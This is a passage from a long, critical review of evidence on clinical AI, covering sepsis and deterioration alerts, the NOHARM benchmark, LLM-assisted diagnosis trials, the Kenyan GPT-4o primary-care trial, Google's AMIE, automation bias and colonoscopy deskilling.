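Most studies of sepsis alerts do not measure what happens to patients in practice. Only three of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, did so.

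Some of the most widely reported results come from TREWS, which monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals over two years, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. The main analysis covered 6,877 sepsis patients whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

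This comparison cannot show that TREWS saved lives, because every patient in it had triggered an alert. The two groups differed in how quickly a clinician responded, which was not randomly assigned. Doctors confirm sepsis quickly when the signs are typical, but confusing cases take longer and may be more dangerous regardless of the software. A fast response is also more likely on a well-staffed ward, where patients get better care in other ways. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but could account only for what the records contained. Scientific American reported that one of them, Saria, had founded the company that developed TREWS.

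*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), a more recent study, has the same weakness. It found arrests in 1.06% of flagged patients whom clinicians reassessed or treated within 24 hours and in 2.07% of the other flagged patients. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that in-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after emergency nurses began to receive an AI alert, but this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things may have changed over the same period.

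Randomised trials of sepsis alerts have been less impressive. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) combined the seven trials found up to June 2024, which included 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. Patients received antibiotics only about five minutes sooner. The gain in speed was larger in one trial in an American emergency department, where an alert that also went to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours.

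A much larger trial, SCREEN, tested a simple rule instead of an AI model. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) covered 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals. The software raised an alert when a patient had two of three danger signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. All wards began with the alerts hidden and switched them on at randomly chosen times. Almost the same share of patients died with visible alerts (3.2%) as without (3.1%). After adjustment for the period and other differences, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts. Some adjustment was necessary because the alert group came later in the pandemic and had more than twice the rate of Covid-19 on admission. Still, a benefit that appears only after adjustment is less convincing. The alert group also had more new dialysis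 and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on.

The best result for AI comes from CONCERN, which predicts deterioration of any kind by analysing how nurses keep records. A worried nurse checks a patient more often and writes more notes, and the model turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red icon that the whole team can see. Like antibiotic orders, these patterns reflect what a clinician already suspects, but here they are useful because the doctor may not know that the nurse is worried.

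Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 hospital units to show the icon or not. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays between 2020 and 2022. In the group with the icon, 181 patients died, compared with 265 in the slightly smaller group without it. After adjustment, the risk of death was 36% lower with the icon (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% higher, perhaps because staff acted sooner.

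That is a large effect for a coloured icon, and there are two reasons for caution. NEJM Journal Watch calculated that the system prevented one death for every 250 patients, but this uses the raw death rates, and the group without the icon included 12 intensive care units while the other had 9. The 36% figure allows for time in intensive care, but it counts only deaths that were a patient's first serious event, so it leaves out people who died after developing sepsis or having an unplanned transfer. The extra transfers are too few to explain the whole difference, but a count of all deaths would be stronger evidence.

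*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026), a newer trial, found no benefit from displaying patients' changing risk on an 85-bed heart ward. The trial covered 10,422 visits. Like CONCERN, the display did not require any particular response. Staff undermined the comparison by moving sicker patients into beds with the display, and the analysis excluded the 11% of patients who moved into or out of such beds.

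Deterioration alerts may therefore save lives, but the randomised evidence is not strong for sepsis alerts or for AI alerts in general. Researchers need to repeat the CONCERN trial elsewhere, especially where nurses keep records differently. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, the Taiwanese trial of heart-tracing alerts, also found fewer deaths, but it tested a different kind of model.

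The evidence is weaker for the products that hospitals use most. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were running version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, and more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1. Wong and colleagues did not test whether version 2 reduces deaths. Epic also sells a general Deterioration Index. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024), a non-randomised study at one hospital, found that emergencies fell by 10.4 percentage points among patients exposed to an alert based on such a model. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes a study in which alerts went straight to the hospital's emergency team and deaths were lower, though this too was only an association.

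### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 30 would deteriorate without extra care. Staff respond and prevent 10 of those deteriorations. The records then show 20 deteriorations among the 100 flagged patients, so the model's positive predictive value appears to be 20%, even though it was right about 30%. The model will look less accurate the more deteriorations staff prevent. Retraining it on these records could be harmful, because the new version would learn that patients with those warning signs usually recover and might stop flagging them.

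Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Under the usual research definition of sepsis, an infection counts as suspected when a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, and a patient with organ trouble from another cause is then recorded as a case of sepsis that the model predicted. Wong and colleagues checked for signs of this and found that sepsis rates had not changed after version 2 was introduced, which is reassuring.

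The clearest way to separate these effects is to calculate scores for some patients without showing them to staff, as SCREEN did on its control wards. This is harder once hospitals depend on a model. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study already used sepsis alerts in daily care, so they could not turn the alerts off to run both versions without staff seeing the results.

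## Do language models improve doctors' decisions?

A sepsis alert flags one condition, but a doctor who consults an LLM usually wants to know what the illness might be, which tests to order, which drug to give and when to see the patient again. An answer can be right on most of these points and dangerously wrong on one, so researchers need a way to grade the whole plan. The most thorough attempt is NOHARM, a benchmark that Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced in *First, do NOHARM* and have since extended to models from 2026.

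### How NOHARM grades advice

NOHARM's cases are based on real requests for advice that primary care doctors at Stanford sent electronically to specialists in 2023 and 2024. The researchers chose 100, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details so that nobody could recognise the patients. They also made ten variants of each case by changing details that should not affect the advice, such as an unrelated illness in the patient's past.

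In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug. Her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the dose, contacting her cancer specialist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with extra medication and a slower infusion. Wu and colleagues present GPT-5.5's answer as strong and Gemini's as weak.

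To grade answers like these, the researchers listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in the 100 cases. Three doctors independently rated each action from 1 to 9. An answer should include actions rated 7 or more and leave out those rated 3 or less. The further the rating is from 5, the worse the mistake. Leaving out an action rated 9 is a severe error, and so is recommending one rated 1, but only if all three doctors rated it that way. Software built on another LLM checks each answer against the list. Its grades matched doctors' grades about as closely as the doctors' grades matched one another.

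Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical articles and guidelines before answering. Depending on the system, the advice contained a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest a critical test. Every model did worse on variants of the cases that changed irrelevant details.

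For comparison, the researchers also scored an imaginary doctor who does nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every LLM did better, but this is a weak test. In the other 63% of cases, there was no single step whose omission all three doctors rated as severe, so doing nothing passed. A system with severe errors in 24.6% of cases has only about a third fewer than doing nothing, while a system with severe errors in 2.9% of cases has over 90% fewer.

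The main NOHARM score also counts smaller mistakes. It combines precision, the share of a system's recommendations that the experts approved of, with recall, the share of the approved actions that the system mentioned. Both give 24 points to an action in the severe class, 8 to a moderate one and 1 to a mild one. The formula is

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose a case requires three actions, one crucial, one moderate and one mild, worth 33 points in total. An answer includes the moderate and mild actions, plus one mildly wrong suggestion. Its precision is 9 ÷ 10, or 90%, but its recall is 9 ÷ 33, or 27%, so it scores 0.42. Adding the crucial action would raise the score to 0.99.

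"Potential for harm" describes what could happen if a doctor followed the advice exactly and did nothing more. Wu and colleagues warn against treating it as a rate of injured patients, since a real doctor might order the missing test anyway. The grading was also strict, often counting an action as omitted if the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which some doctors would take for granted. The cases were puzzling outpatient problems, so the error rates may be quite different in hospital wards or routine visits.

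### Doctors with an AI adviser

In April 2026 the same researchers tested whether AI helps doctors with these cases. Each of 101 US generalists wrote plans for two cases with ordinary references such as internet search, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The order varied, and each doctor served as their own comparison. Plans from both conditions that allowed AI scored higher than those written with ordinary references.

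The assisted doctors still scored below leading models working alone. Some never used the AI, and those who did averaged fewer than two exchanges per case. They also left out many of its good suggestions. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or the model's, which means the doctors were contributing something GPT-5.4 had missed.

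Part of the gap may reflect what doctors write down rather than their judgement. A complete list scores higher, and an LLM produces one without effort. A busy doctor may not bother to write that the patient should come back if the fever returns, even when the instructions ask for a comprehensive plan.

Doctors also left much of the AI's help unused in a trial that measured diagnosis instead of treatment plans. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult written cases to 97 doctors, about three quarters of them kidney specialists. The doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 37.2% of answers without AI and 57.5% with suggestions from GPT-5. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%.

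Doctors in the AI group of the nephrology trial first answered unaided and could then revise. They began with a wrong diagnosis in 178 answers where GPT-5 had the right one, and corrected only 85 of them. Bad suggestions rarely did harm. Of 69 answers that were right at first, one became wrong after a mistaken suggestion. The before-and-after figures overstate the benefit, because doctors in the AI group were right only 25.4% of the time before they saw the suggestions, compared with 37.2% in the control group. The AI group may have tried less hard at first because they knew help was coming.

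*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine doctors adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the adviser was an AI or a human specialist. Distrust of machines may therefore not explain why doctors ignore good advice. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that doctors judge suggestions against the reasoning they have already done. A doctor who has settled on one diagnosis may find reasons to dismiss another, whether an AI or a person proposes it.

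Other recent trials with written cases have found gains. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they used an LLM that cited its sources, though the citations could also lead them to trust wrong answers. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Those with an LLM identified the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the LLM users made the correct diagnosis and none of the other students did. People with less training may gain the most, though a student can copy the right answer from an LLM without reasoning any better.

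### The Kenyan trial

Written cases cannot show whether patients recover. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM with real patients at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. The care there is provided by clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. Clinical officers in Kenya often have no senior doctor to consult.

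While an officer typed notes into the record system, GPT-4o (the May 2025 release) analysed them and returned advice with a signal that was green for no issues, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones. The advice came automatically, and the officer was free to ignore it.

The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers, 52 to work with the AI and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Staff who did not know each patient's group made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors decided which events counted.

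Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher.

### How the raw and adjusted figures can disagree

The raw percentages slightly favour care without the AI, but the adjusted figure favours care with it, probably because the two groups of patients were spread differently across the clinics. With only about six officers per clinic, random assignment could easily leave some clinics with a larger share of AI patients than others. The Zimmerman clinic accounted for 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic accounted for 2% and 13%. If some clinics see sicker patients, the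 raw comparison mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of the clinic.

An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 5 of 500 (1.0%) | 13 of 1,000 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 35 of 1,500 (2.3%) | 33 of 1,500 (2.2%) |

Patients with the AI do better in each clinic but slightly worse overall, because two thirds of them attend the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

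The adjusted figure is the better guide to the Kenyan trial because it comes from the planned analysis and largely compares officers within the same clinic. The estimates favoured the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulled the clinics' estimates towards one another, so this agreement is weaker evidence than if each clinic had been estimated separately. Overall, the trial suggests about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, though the results are also consistent with no benefit.

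### Better notes, but no measurable change in outcomes

The AI did improve the diagnoses and treatment plans that officers wrote. In the 2,000 visits whose records the panel graded, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. For example, if 70% of plans were appropriate without the AI, 71% higher odds would raise that share to about 80%.

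Better plans could improve outcomes only slightly, because 98% of patients avoided treatment failure even without the AI. About 60% had a fever or infection, and many such illnesses clear up whatever the officer does. The researchers had also designed the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, so it was likely to miss a smaller benefit. They estimate that confirming a modest effect on rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

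The notes may also have improved more than the care did, because the panel graded the written record, and officers could copy the AI's comments on their notes into it. The trial found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics and antimalarials correctly, or in how they managed high blood pressure. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the LLM cost 4 cents.

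Officers also often ignored good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red signals and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 195 of the 1,000 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The clinics were also unusually well run, with regular audits of their clinicians' work, so the tool might achieve more where standards are lower.

### What "safe" means in this trial

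Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the AI was safe, but their data can rule out only fairly common harms. Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 serious events to the AI (27 hospital admissions and six deaths). In the main analysis, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the group without it died or were admitted to hospital. The confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the odds could be 70% lower with the AI or almost twice as high.

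Unlike the Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI, this trial did not set in advance how large an increase in harm it had to rule out. Even if the AI harmed none of the 4,693 patients, the underlying rate of harm could still be as high as about 1 in 1,600, or some 600 people in a million consultations. Reviewers may also struggle to recognise some harms, such as a wrong diagnosis that nobody questioned because the signal was green.

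The panel rated 42 of the 1,000 pieces of red-signal advice as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and an earlier Kenyan review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of 1,469 visits. The trial is still reassuring about ordinary use with a clinician in charge, but it provides little evidence about emergencies because it excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation or referral.

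### AMIE and the heart specialists

Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) has been tested twice with real patients or their records. The first study, *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), used the records of 107 past patients from a Stanford centre for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient. One, chosen at random, could read AMIE's assessment and question it, while the other worked without it. A subspecialist who did not know which cardiologist had used AMIE then judged both assessments.

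| Subspecialists' judgement | With AMIE | Without AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred this assessment overall | 46.7% | 32.7% |
| Clinically significant error | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Important content missing | 17.8% | 37.4% |

AMIE, which ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, also produced hallucinations, which are statements that nothing in the record supports. The cardiologists using it reported a hallucination that was probably clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. In one case, AMIE described abnormal ridges of heart muscle that the scan report did not mention, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. The true rate may be higher, because a hallucination counted only if the cardiologist noticed it.

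AMIE had only written test reports, without the dates. It once flagged two measurements of a heart's pumping strength as contradictory, but the patient had received treatment between the tests. The cardiologists could see the original scans, so they could catch mistakes of this kind.

The reduction in errors is encouraging, but the numbers are small, with 14 flawed assessments instead of 26. The statistical tests treated the 107 cases as independent, although the same nine doctors wrote all the assessments, so the results are less certain than they appear. The study didn't change any patient's treatment, and the outcome it measured was another doctor's opinion. The cardiologists also worked without taking a history or examining the patient, and all the patients had already reached a specialist centre.

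### AMIE in a clinic

For the second test, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 adults seeking care at a Boston primary care practice between April and November 2025 (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). Each described their complaint to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked follow-up questions and suggested possible diagnoses, and the doctor who would see the patient received the transcript. The first 50 chats used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest used the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash.

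A doctor watched every chat live, ready to interrupt if there was a risk of harm. None of the 100 chats was interrupted for this reason, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The supervisors did step in to clarify some points. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026), which summarises the version published in The Lancet, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

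Eight weeks after the appointments, doctors reviewed the charts of the 98 patients who had attended. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities had included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 cases (90%). Its first choice was right in 55 (56%). These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 of the cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the final diagnosis was a clinician's judgement, and the clinician might have read AMIE's list before making it.

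Raters who did not know the source of each plan found AMIE's and the doctors' plans similar in overall quality and safety, but judged the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The Boston comparison was uneven because the doctors could examine the patient and had access to the AMIE transcript. Cost was also a problem in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026), which reports that the tests and referrals LLMs recommended in 200 cases cost 3.2 times as much as physicians' choices.

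Doctors who had read the transcript said it helped them prepare in 33 of 44 visits. Google announced the Lancet paper in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether visits went better than they would have without AMIE. The study also admitted only English speakers with a computer and excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. A newer version of AMIE can hold video consultations, but Google has tested it only in simulations, according to *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026).

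### Would AI do better without the doctor?

On written cases, AI alone has repeatedly scored higher than doctors using it. Bentegeac and colleagues describe their own trial and two others, one led by Goh and one by Everett. O'Sullivan and colleagues give more details of Goh's trial, which used GPT-4.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh's trial (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 16 points above both groups |
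| Everett's trial | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on the workflow | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues (GPT-5) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The percentages cannot be compared between trials because the trials used different cases and scoring. But the order is the same in every trial, and NOHARM's randomised study had a similar result with a 2026 model.

As an AI improves, a doctor checking its answers has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overrule by mistake, so checking could end up removing more right answers than it adds. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor corrects 4 of the 10 wrong answers but mistakenly overrules 9 of the 90 right ones. Together they get 85 right, 5 fewer than the AI alone. If a better model is right in 96 cases and the doctor corrects and overrules at the same rates, together they get about 88 right, 8 fewer than the model alone.

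Every mistake has equal weight in this argument, but a doctor's few corrections might be the ones that save a life. Doctors could also learn to overrule the AI more selectively. NOHARM found that combined plans would have beaten both the doctors and GPT-5.4, which suggests that there is something to gain, though a second AI might provide some of that gain. When Wu and colleagues had models review one another's advice, teams of models from different companies did better than a model reviewing its own work, provided that a strong model went last.

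A more serious objection is that nearly all of these comparisons used written cases, in which somebody had already picked out the relevant facts. In the diagnostic trials, each case also had one right answer. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of LLMs in medicine, in which only 19 of the studies using real-world data were randomised trials. The LLMs outperformed people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians more experienced. Many of those models are now out of date, so current ones would probably do better. The effect of realism is harder to dismiss, since a better model still depends on the information it receives.

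*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* is a newer comparison that used real patients' data. It tested how well a ChatGPT model and two intensive-care specialists predicted which patients with a brain haemorrhage would later lose blood supply to part of the brain. The model was not inferior to the specialists in the main analysis, but at the earliest stage this no longer held when the researchers reduced its estimates to the four risk categories the doctors had used. The model also tended to overstate the danger, and its stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. Unreliable confidence matters for an AI working alone, because it would have to recognise when to call a doctor.

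AI alone probably already gives better written advice than most generalists when it has all the relevant facts. That is a good reason to let it offer a second opinion on every difficult referral, but it does not show that AI could run a clinic. In a clinic, even the purpose of a visit can be unclear. In the Boston study, two patients who began a chat with AMIE wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their booking. The researchers had to exclude both patients because one concern related to pregnancy and the other to mental health.

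## Can clinicians catch the AI's mistakes, and do they lose skill by relying on it?

The usual safeguard against AI mistakes is a clinician who checks the output. It worked when a cardiologist questioned AMIE's description of abnormal heart muscle and the system withdrew the claim. But the clinician needs time to check, the ability to tell good advice from bad, and the freedom to overrule the software.

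Automation bias leads clinicians to accept bad advice from AI, but they can also distrust AI too much and overlook good advice. In the NOHARM study, for example, doctors left out many of GPT-5.4's good suggestions. Measures that reduce one of these errors may increase the other.

### Is there time to check?

*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from LLMs, describes a randomised trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than doctors without it but took longer. People are more likely to defer to an AI when its output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

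In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. They worked under time pressure in some assessments, to test its effect. In 560 assessments with AI, they changed their answer 67 times on whether the percentage was above or below a 25% threshold. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

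Those 38 cases are about 7% of the assessments, and the share was similar with and without time pressure. Under pressure, however, the experts' estimates ended up further from the truth, though the researchers had too little data to test this difference statistically. The 7% also understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right.

### Experiments with wrong advice

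The most direct way to measure automation bias is to give clinicians bad advice on purpose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that did this in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's advice. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

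Physicians offered flawed advice from ChatGPT scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered correct advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the gap on those cases was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of physicians consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen the errors.

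The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from physicians missing out on correct advice rather than being misled by the errors. Other experiments had an AI-free baseline. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline. Inexperience seems to increase the risk. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more training were much less prone to automation bias, though the sample was small.

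*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* shows that clinicians both accept bad advice and reject good advice. Its 46 dermatology doctors answered each question alone, then saw the answer and citations of an AI built on the open model Llama-4 Scout, and could revise. When the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor did not switch to the right answer in 61 of 171 cases (36%). When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). The AI still improved the doctors' accuracy overall, because it was right much more often than they were in these disagreements.

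Doctors who thought a citation supported the AI's wrong answer kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 cases for those who saw no support. Trusting a well-supported answer is sensible on average, since the AI was right on 93% of questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 66% of the others. But the doctors rated the citations themselves, so some may have seen support because the answer had already persuaded them.

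Automation bias does less damage when the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists were led into error by adopting the wrong output in 12 of those cases, which is one in ten of the AI's errors and 0.2% of all observations. A better model makes fewer errors, but clinicians may trust it more and accept a larger share of them, because people who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one.

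Clinicians may also copy an AI's opinion wholesale less often with real patients than in experiments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, researchers compared the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment with the notes of those who had not, and could tell them apart little better than chance. This suggests little wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the physicians had mostly ignored the chatbot.

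### The Kenyan safety review

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* shows what happened to good and bad advice in ordinary practice. It covers the same 16 clinics as the Kenyan randomised trial, but an earlier version of the tool. Between July and September 2024, clinical officers could press a button to have GPT-4o comment on their notes. Physicians then reviewed the officer's first notes, the AI's advice and the final record for 1,469 consultations in which the officer had used the button.

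The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8%) and rated 37 of them as major safety concerns. Unsuitable medication was the most common problem. In 67 of the 115 consultations, this advice reached the final record, fully in 25 and partly in 42. Follow-up reviews found no patient who was harmed as a result.

The AI also helped officers correct their own mistakes. Their first notes raised a safety concern in 547 consultations (37%). After seeing the advice, officers reduced the risk in 118 consultations, or 8.0% of the total. The review's abstract says the risk was "fully mitigated" in all 118, but the detailed results show full mitigation in 67 and partial improvement in the other 51. In another 362 consultations, officers kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the AI.

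Officers therefore acted on good advice in more cases than bad advice, 118 against 67. But they adopted 58% of the harmful advice and only 22% of the beneficial advice, which is why the researchers call the uptake asymmetric. The 22% appears to be a share of all the notes with a safety concern, including some on which the AI gave no useful help. Among only the consultations in which the AI did help, the figure is about 25%, still far below 58%.

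Officers' tendency to change nothing could explain part of this asymmetry, so it doesn't necessarily mean that they found bad advice more convincing. They made no AI-related changes in 62% of consultations. When the researchers re-examined the major safety concerns, many turned out to be matters of judgement, and most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the officer's notes. An officer who ignored that endorsement and changed nothing would seem to have adopted harmful advice. Even so, neither the officer nor the AI would have caught the mistake.

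The review had no comparison group, and officers chose when to consult the AI, so it cannot show whether care became safer overall. Officers may have ignored good advice partly because they had lost confidence in the tool. In a parallel study, clinicians at these clinics said this happened when its advice did not fit local conditions, for instance when it suggested a drug they could not get. The AI also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal without allowing for Nairobi's altitude. A clinician can easily dismiss a mistake like that, but may then be less inclined to believe the next warning.

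### Are clinicians free to overrule it?

The Kenyan officers had full authority over their decisions. Nurses describe having less control in *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report based partly on focus groups. It opens with a night shift worked by "Susan", a fictional nurse whose story combines the experiences of real ones. Susan had asked not to work the shift, but all week she could not find anyone on the staff able to override the AI scheduling system. While she is on her way to check one patient, a remote "virtual nurse" sends her to another. Later, checking AI-written summaries and orders for errors adds to her work.

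Wells and Park also argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error. Their publisher, the AI Now Institute, is a critic of the AI industry. A composite character also cannot show how common these problems are. A representative survey asking nurses how often they had tried to overrule a system, and what happened next, would be much stronger evidence. Still, the scheduling example shows a real weakness in the safeguard, since a nurse may spot a bad decision immediately and find that nobody on duty can change it.

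### The Polish colonoscopy study

Clinicians usually need some ability to do a task themselves to check an AI's work on it. If they lose that ability by leaving the task to AI, which is known as deskilling, they will become worse at catching its mistakes over time. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

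The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial in which doctors used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

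Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

An observational study cannot exclude other causes, most obviously a change in the patients. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have examined them less thoroughly. The researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.

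Another odd result is that doctors using the AI software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either their unaided performance had fallen so far that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Chance may also have contributed. The largest falls were in the two centres that started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to drop back on their own. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per colonoscopy was almost unchanged.

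Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time for someone with decades of experience to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become less attentive. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to the software become less motivated and focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less while AI was searching for polyps. Inattention would be just as bad for patients, but it should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

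The study also raises the possibility that the randomised trials of colonoscopy AI exaggerated its benefit, because doctors in those trials may have done worse than usual when the software was off.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

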